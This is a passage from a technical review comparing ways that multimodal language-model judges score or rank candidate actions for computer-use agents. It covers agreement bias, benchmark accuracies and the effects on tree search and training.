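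Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness in a model's choice of words, cut the disagreement to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Like voting, this makes a judge more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. Yagubyan had no reference labels, so a judge that consistently preferred longer answers would look perfectly reliable. The two judges picked the same winner in only 22 of the 29 tasks, and rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases.

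Yagubyan's data don't quite support the paper's conclusion that forced choices "amplify non-existent quality differences". Its main argument against comparison is that the judges picked winners even though the average score gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. But a single score had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.12, and two identical answers would differ by about 0.1 on average. The observed gaps are two to four times as large, so at least some of the pairs probably did differ in the judge's view. The paper's significance test measured only whether one model's answers scored higher across all 29 tasks.

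The same figures suggest that single scores are even less stable than single comparisons. If two answers differ by 0.36 points and each score has an error of 0.6, scoring each answer once puts them in the right order about 66% of the time. If they differ by 0.19 points, the order is right about 59% of the time. A single comparison matched the judge's usual verdict 86% of the time. These figures are rough because the calculation uses averages for every pair, but they don't support independent scoring.

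The study is a hard test because it uses only two small judges and deliberately close pairs. Yagubyan expects more consistency where the difference is obvious. Close pairs are still relevant to a search, because an agent often proposes several reasonable actions from the same screen.

### When a wrong distinction matters

A judge's mistakes about close pairs do less damage than its flip rate suggests, if the candidates are close in value and don't just look similar. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) trained agents on comparisons alone, in simulations where the true rewards were known. Training collapsed when a quarter of the comparisons were wrong at random, but was barely affected when the same share of errors fell mainly on near-ties. Yu also proves that errors concentrated on near-ties leave the average direction of the training updates unchanged, as long as the judge is right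 more than half the time for every size of gap in value.

However, when a real language-model judge made the comparisons, Yu's agents landed successfully far less often than agents trained on perfect comparisons, although they did learn an extra requirement written in plain language. Early in training, nearly all landing attempts failed in similar ways, and the judge was close to guessing which failure was better. Without useful feedback on its failures, an agent has trouble improving enough for the differences between its attempts to become clear. Search is more vulnerable to the judge's errors than training, since it may act on a single wrong verdict with no later comparisons to average out the error.

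A forced difference between equivalent siblings does little harm. Suppose opening a menu by mouse and opening it by keyboard both deserve 0.50, but the judge gives them 0.55 and 0.45. With $c$ at 0.5, Alpha-UCT tries the first action once. If it finds nothing better there, the sums are 0.90 and 0.95, and the search moves to the second action. If either action leads to success, the false difference does no harm. If neither does, the search wastes a visit on a duplicate, as it would have with equal scores.

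It is different when two actions look equivalent but one does lasting harm. Suppose the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, and one action deletes only those while another clears everything the browser has stored, including saved passwords. Both final screenshots may show an empty search result for "Amazon". A judge that misses the difference will pick the harmful action about half the time, or more often if a shorter path looks more efficient. Asking it 11 times won't help if it misses the same thing every time, and forcing it to prefer one action hides that it had no good reason to choose. If the judge could declare a tie, the agent could look more closely or prefer an action it can undo.

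Agent Alpha carries out every sibling action before judging any of them, so any damage from an action happens before the comparison. Restoring a virtual machine's snapshot can undo that damage, but on a user's own computer the judge would have to assess actions before the agent carries them out, without the final screenshots.

Comparison can also favour the worse action when its harm is rare. In an example from Yu, a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one earns 1 nine times in ten and loses 20 otherwise. The risky action averages −1.1 but wins 90% of comparisons, so training on comparisons favours it, and more comparisons strengthen that preference.

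Independent scores would avoid this mistake only if the scale went low enough to reflect the size of the loss, and Agent Alpha's scale stops at −1. If the risky action scores 0.6 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise, it averages 0.44 and still beats a safe action that scores 0.3. Under the max backup, the average doesn't matter, because a later −1 leaves the 0.6 unchanged.

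## How reliable multimodal judges are when reward is sparse

Every format depends on the judge correctly identifying what an action did. When reward is sparse, the search gets no other information until the task ends, so it can't detect the judge's mistakes before then. Judges that read screenshots also tend to make the same mistake, approving attempts that failed.

### Agreement bias

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, call this tendency "agreement bias". They had a dozen models judge about 1,300 attempts at tasks on websites and in OSWorld. The agents succeeded in 47% of the web tasks and 22% of the OSWorld tasks. Each judge saw the screenshots and actions of a whole attempt and answered "success", "partial success" or "failure". The researchers counted partial success as failure. They took the correct answers from the benchmarks' scripts, after fixing errors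 in the web scripts.

The table shows the results for five of the judges, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a remedy described below.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Successes accepted, with remedy | Failures caught, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 34% | 90% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 40% | 92% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 88% | 76% |
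| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | 87% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 78% | 85% | 87% |

Missed failures do the most harm when successes are rare. On the OSWorld attempts, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 97% of the successes and 37% of the failures. Since only 22% of the attempts had succeeded, the share of accepted attempts that were real successes was

$$\frac{0.22 \times 0.97}{0.22 \times 0.97 + 0.78 \times 0.37} \approx 0.43$$

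If only 5% of the attempts had succeeded, the share would have been 12%. A tree search is probably closer to the 5% case, because most of the branches it tries fail.

Some common fixes barely helped or made the judge worse. On the web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 47% of failures with one verdict and 48% with a majority vote over eight. Voting helps only if a judge is right more than half the time, and this judge's individual verdicts on failed web attempts were right 48% of the time. When "success" and "failure" were the only answers allowed, it caught 36% of failures.

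The remedy uses two prompts. In the first, the judge sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a good attempt would involve. In the second, it judges the attempt using that description. If the task is to buy the cheapest phone case, the judge might first write that the agent should sort the cases by price. It is then more likely to object when the agent buys the first search result. Doing both steps in one prompt worked less well, because the models could see the attempt and anchored their description to it.

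The remedy also makes judges reject a few more successful attempts. Some of these succeeded by luck, for example when the first search result happened to be the cheapest. The script accepts these attempts because it only checks what the agent bought.

Andrade and colleagues then let a judge interrupt agents and send them back to work. On the web tasks, the agent's success rate was 45% without a judge, 46% with an ordinary judge and 54% with the two-step judge. On OSWorld, the rates were 22%, 24% and 27%. A simulated robot arm hung up a tool in 24%, 16% and 32% of trials, but each rate comes from only 50 trials, with 12, 8 and 16 successes.

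### Leniency that comparison can't cancel

Judging siblings in a shared call cancels leniency that raises every sibling's score equally, but agreement bias raises some scores more than others. Judges already accept most successes, so the bias mainly raises the scores of failures. Suppose one branch deserves 1 and another deserves 0, but the judge gives them 0.95 and 0.70. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.25, and subtracting the same amount from both scores doesn't restore it.

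Seeing both branches might still help the judge detect what the failed one lacks, as it did with V1's programs. But this gain in perception would have to outweigh the added difficulty of telling more screenshots apart.

A comparison also can't show that every sibling failed, so the search still needs an absolute verdict to determine when to stop or abandon a branch. If a judge accepted each failed branch with an independent probability of 37%, it would accept at least one of five failed siblings 90% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a judge that wrongly accepts one sibling often wrongly accepts the others too.

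*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a judge's approvals are less reliable when it gets many chances to approve. The paper compares two existing ways of judging on 1,409 attempts collected from five benchmarks, with scripts as the ground truth. One method shows the judge the last two screenshots. The other goes through the attempt screen by screen and stops as soon as the judge marks the task complete. With Qwen3-VL-30B as the judge, 78% of the attempts accepted by the first method were real successes, compared with 59% for the second. A search with 100 nodes gives its judge even more chances to approve a failure.

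However, a judge that is lenient in one set-up can be strict in another. GPT-5 accepted fewer than 10% of the successes when it judged the same attempts screen by screen, but 86% in the test by Andrade and colleagues. The prompt and the evidence can evidently change a judge's strictness as much as the choice of model.

### Current judges on whole attempts

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 attempts at tasks on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Three people labelled each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. The judges saw the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions.

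| Judge | Accuracy, all attempts | Failures caught, all | Accuracy, hard attempts | Failures caught, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9% | 86.2% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 69.0% | 39.4% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 46.3% | 31.1% | 1.5% |

Most of the 284 hard attempts are ones on which the human labellers disagreed. About 70% of the 284 are failures, so rejecting every attempt would have matched Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy. Opus did better than its accuracy suggests, because it accepted about 70% of the successes. Stronger models released since July may do better.

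In two thirds of their errors, the judges accepted an unfinished task. Sun and colleagues think this happens because judges rely on the agent's own account. When they removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, 22.7% of verdicts changed. Showing different screenshots changed only 5% to 7%, no more than the 6% to 9% that changed when the same judge ran again with some randomness. Judges were also worst at catching failures that depended on reading the screen correctly.

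But the agent's account can't fully explain the leniency, because Andrade and colleagues left out the text the agents had written and their judges were still lenient.

Adding more judges helps little. A majority vote of the three best judges was about one percentage point more accurate than the best one alone, because they tend to be wrong about the same attempts. On 99% of attempts, at least one judge in the pool was right, but a vote doesn't reveal which one.

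*OSReward* also tests how well judges assess successful attempts, which people had rated for efficiency and for how well they matched the user's intent. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rank these qualities better than they score them, but ranking is not clearly better when each measure is compared with its baseline. The best judge, GPT-5.5, identified the right level 63.5% of the time, averaged so that each level counts equally, while always giving the same rating would get about 42%. Its AUC, the chance that the better of two attempts gets the higher score, was 66.7%, while guessing would get 50%. The judges also rated every attempt separately, so this wasn't a test of comparing attempts side by side.

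AgentRewardBench is an older benchmark of 1,302 attempts at web tasks, also labeled by humans. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter judge that reached an F1 score of 76.6% on it. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, with recall, the share of successful attempts that were accepted. The web benchmarks' own scripts have an F1 of 67.1%, because they reject 44% of the attempts that people consider successful. So when an experiment uses scripts as its ground truth, a judge may appear more lenient than it is because the scripts wrongly rejected some successful attempts.

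Longer attempts are harder to judge. In *GUIDE*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 932 attempts at e-commerce tasks. The accuracy of an earlier judge, WebJudge, fell from 92.9% on attempts with fewer than 10 steps to 75.0% on those with 50 to 80. Their own method divides an attempt into subtasks and judges each one before giving an overall verdict. Its accuracy stayed between 93% and 98% at every length. On AgentRewardBench, its precision was 89.2%, compared with 83.8% for the scripts.

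### From single actions to siblings

A judge of whole attempts can look at the final screen, but a search needs verdicts on single actions much earlier. Some benchmarks test these verdicts too. *CUARewardBench* (2025) uses attempts at OSWorld tasks in which people marked 346 important actions as good or bad. Shang, Liu and colleagues published the newest scores in October 2026, in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*. They tested both GPT-5 with prompts from two earlier projects and their own method.

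The last column of the table is calculated rather than measured. The calculation assumes that one of five sibling actions is good and four are bad, that the judge's errors are independent, and that the search picks at random among the actions the judge accepts, or among all five if it accepts none.

| Judge | Good actions accepted | Bad actions rejected | Accuracy | Picks the good sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
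| GPT-5, first prompt | 92.3% | 61.6% | 77.7% | 44% |
| GPT-5, second prompt | 64.8% | 86.0% | 74.9% | 53% |
| Method of Shang and colleagues | 87.8% | 73.9% | 81.3% | 53% |

A judge that is right about 81% of single actions might therefore pick the right sibling only about half the time. GPT-5 is more accurate with the first prompt but picks the right sibling less often, because it could wrongly accept any of the four bad actions. When most siblings are bad, strictness matters more than overall accuracy. A judge that gave graded scores would break some of the ties and do better than this calculation suggests.

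The checklist experiment in *Web-Shepherd* tested how well judges pick one good action from five. The gap between GPT-4o and the specially trained judge was much larger than any format effect in this field, but it reflects both training and errors across a whole sequence of choices.

Wan and colleagues had people label every step of 278 attempts, 5,634 steps in all. About 500 were wrong. The strongest version of their judge found 43% of the wrong steps, and 49% of the steps it marked as wrong were wrong. Its F1 was 74.9% for whole attempts and 45.7% for wrong steps. These two figures aren't directly comparable because wrong steps are rare, which lowers F1. The researchers also made the test deliberately difficult by keeping attempts whose outcome their own judge had found unclear.

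### Format comparisons with images

Agent Alpha's ablation, in which joint scoring had a 6.3-point advantage, is still the most direct comparison of formats for judging sibling actions from screenshots. Several other systems use a judge to choose among proposed actions before the agent acts, but each was tested with only one format.

In *GTA1* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes eight actions at each step. A judge reads all eight along with the current screenshot and picks one. In the paper's OSWorld experiments, o3 both proposed and judged the actions.

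By contrast, *GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge to score each proposed action separately, using 52,000 actions that people had labelled as right or wrong. *GAIA* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also scores each of eight proposals separately, with a judge trained on about 270,000 actions. *GAIA* labelled these actions as correct if they matched what a person had done on the same screen, so a good alternative could count as wrong.

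| System | How the judge chooses | Test | Success without judge | Success with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1 | Reads eight proposals together | OSWorld, up to 50 steps | 41.3% | 43.4% |
| GTA1 | Reads eight proposals together | OSWorld, up to 100 steps | 43.4% | 45.2% |
| GUI-Shepherd | Scores each proposal alone | AndroidWorld, 116 phone tasks | 32.8% | 37.9% |
| GAIA | Scores each of eight proposals alone | AndroidControl, single recorded steps | 55.8% | 64.5% |

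The gains are larger with independent scoring, but the format probably has little to do with it. GUI-Shepherd and GAIA used judges trained on data from the same benchmarks that tested them, while GTA1 prompted a general model. Chance could also account for much of the gain in GTA1, where 1.8 points is about seven of OSWorld's 369 tasks, and in GUI-Shepherd, where 5.1 points is six of 116. The results do show that a judge can be useful without comparing candidates directly. Finding out which format is better would require training the same judge in both formats.

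The 2024 benchmark MLLM-as-a-Judge had models assess answers to questions about images by scoring them one at a time, choosing between two, or ranking a batch, and compared their judgments with people's. The models agreed with people fairly well on pairs, but much less on scores and batch rankings. This supports pairwise comparison over independent scoring. It is less encouraging for joint scoring, which, like batch ranking, requires the judge to consider many candidates at once.

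RL-VLM-F, a method from the same year for training simulated robots, had a vision-language model choose which of two images was closer to the goal. It trained a reward model on these preferences and used the simulator's own measure of success only for evaluation. The resulting robots generally did better than robots trained on scores for single images. But a reward model can average out mistakes over many comparisons, whereas a search may act on a single comparison. ONI, another training method, tried both labels and rankings in the dungeon game NetHack. Its judge read the game's text messages, so its results are less relevant to screenshots.

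Agent S3's judge compares whole runs by reading a description of what each one changed, then picks one. This is easier than choosing between sibling actions, because an early mistake has usually had visible consequences by the end of a run. However, the agent has to finish every run first, including those that went wrong early.

### What the next screenshot leaves out

Even a judge that reads the screen perfectly may not be able to tell which sibling action is best. Shang and colleagues distinguish between whether the agent carried out an action correctly and whether the action served the task. The screenshots before and after the action are often enough to judge whether it was carried out correctly, but whether it served the task may depend on what happens several steps later.

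Suppose the agent changes a setting in a form that has a "Save" button. The next screenshot shows the new value, which looks like success, but the change is lost if the agent leaves the page without saving. A judge that scores the screenshot highly is reading it correctly. The action was right, but whether it helps depends on a step the agent hasn't taken yet.

Some useful actions change nothing on the screen. To copy an address from an email into a form, an agent has to select the address and press Ctrl+C. The keypress puts the address in the clipboard but doesn't change the screenshot. Agent Alpha's judge has to look for visible progress, so it might well give this action a low score.

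That can waste many rounds of the search. Suppose the judge gives the copying action −0.2, and gives 0.4 to a sibling that opens the form without copying anything. If $c$ is 0.5 and nothing better turns up under the form, Alpha-UCT visits the form five times before it tries copying, which uses a quarter of a 20-round search. Judging the two actions together wouldn't help, and might widen the gap, because opening the form looks like obvious progress next to copying.

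A necessary detour can look even worse, because it moves the screen further from what the user asked for. To reach the settings, for example, the agent may have to close the window it is working in or sign in to an account first. A judge with knowledge of the application may recognise the detour, but a judge that only compares the new screen with the goal will prefer a sibling action that keeps the agent on the right page and leaves it stuck.

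The search can correct some of these mistakes by looking further ahead. If it later explores the copying branch and finds a filled-in form, the branch's value rises. But a max backup never lowers a value, so later evidence can correct Agent Alpha's underestimates but not its overestimates. Agreement bias mostly produces overestimates.

### Captions and judges of single steps

Change captions help with the simpler problem of a judge overlooking what changed. Wan and colleagues tested this by removing parts of their system. One part compares the screenshots from before and after each action and describes the difference in a few lines, much as Agent Alpha's captions do. Another, the Analyze agent, answers questions about one screenshot at a time.

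| Version | F1, whole attempts | F1, wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Without change captions or follow-up questions | 67.1% | 34.3% |
| With change captions | 72.6% | 38.7% |
| With change captions and follow-up questions | 74.9% | 45.7% |

Captions helped with both kinds of judgment, and follow-up questions helped most with single steps. Agent Alpha uses captions but not follow-up questions, so if a caption omits a detail, its judge has to find that detail among all the siblings' screenshots.

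In another experiment, Wan and colleagues always showed the judge the one screenshot that decided the verdict, then added others from the same attempt. The more they added, the worse the judge did. Adding the same amount of meaningless noise did not have this effect, so the problem was not just the length of the prompt. The judge seems to have confused relevant screenshots with similar ones. Sibling screenshots are often nearly identical, so judging them in one call could cause the same problem, though nobody has tested this with siblings. Independent scoring has an advantage here because each call needs only the screenshots before and after one action.

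*GUI-PRA* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same weakness by letting the judge call tools that list the elements on the screen or locate a particular one. The judge also reads a summary of earlier steps instead of the full history. It raised a small agent's average success rate by 14.5% on two phone benchmarks, compared with 8.6% for a standard judge. To keep scores consistent from step to step, the prompt includes the previous action and its score. That score could act as an anchor, like the prior scores in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, but *GUI-PRA* doesn't report testing for this.

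A process judge, which scores the steps of an attempt and not just its outcome, can also wait for later evidence. The method of Shang and colleagues divides a finished attempt into groups of consecutive actions that serve the same subgoal. The judge scores each action with the rest of its group in view, then scores how much the group contributed to the task. The reward for action $t$ in group $k$ is

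$$r_t = r_t^{\text{action}} \times r_k^{\text{group}}$$

If the agent correctly types a query on Bing's home page, the action might get 0.8. But the visit does nothing to change the default search engine, so the group might get 0.2, and the reward is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Copying an address could get a high score because the judge can see the agent paste it two steps later.

This explains part of the method's accuracy in the earlier table, but it also means that a search can't use the method on siblings it has just expanded, because there are no later actions to look at yet. A search could rescore an action after exploring the steps below it, but that would require extra calls and a backup rule that lets values fall as well as rise.

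Process judges are easier to use in training, where each attempt is already finished. Chen and colleagues trained a phone agent with rewards from their judge, and its success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 32.8% to 40.5%. With a reward only at the end of each attempt, it rose to 37.0%, or four fewer tasks than with the judge's rewards.

Wan and colleagues found that a judge could even replace the scripts as the source of reward. They trained two agents on OSWorld tasks from three applications or task areas, using either the scripts or their 9-billion-parameter judge. On new tasks, the agents trained with the judge succeeded 3.3 points more often on average, with a standard error of 1.15 points. Scripts determined success in this test, so the agents had not simply learned to get high scores from the judge. The advantage is surprising given how many mistakes the judge makes. It may come from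 giving partial credit on tasks where every attempt fails, since the scripts would usually give all of those attempts zero reward.

In one of these task areas, they also varied how detailed the judge's reward was. An agent reached 35.9% on new tasks when trained on plain verdicts of success or failure, 33.6% with a continuous score for the whole attempt, and 38.8% when the judge also scored individual steps. Repeated runs typically varied by about two points, so these results only suggest that scoring the steps helps and that a continuous score for the whole attempt doesn't help by itself.
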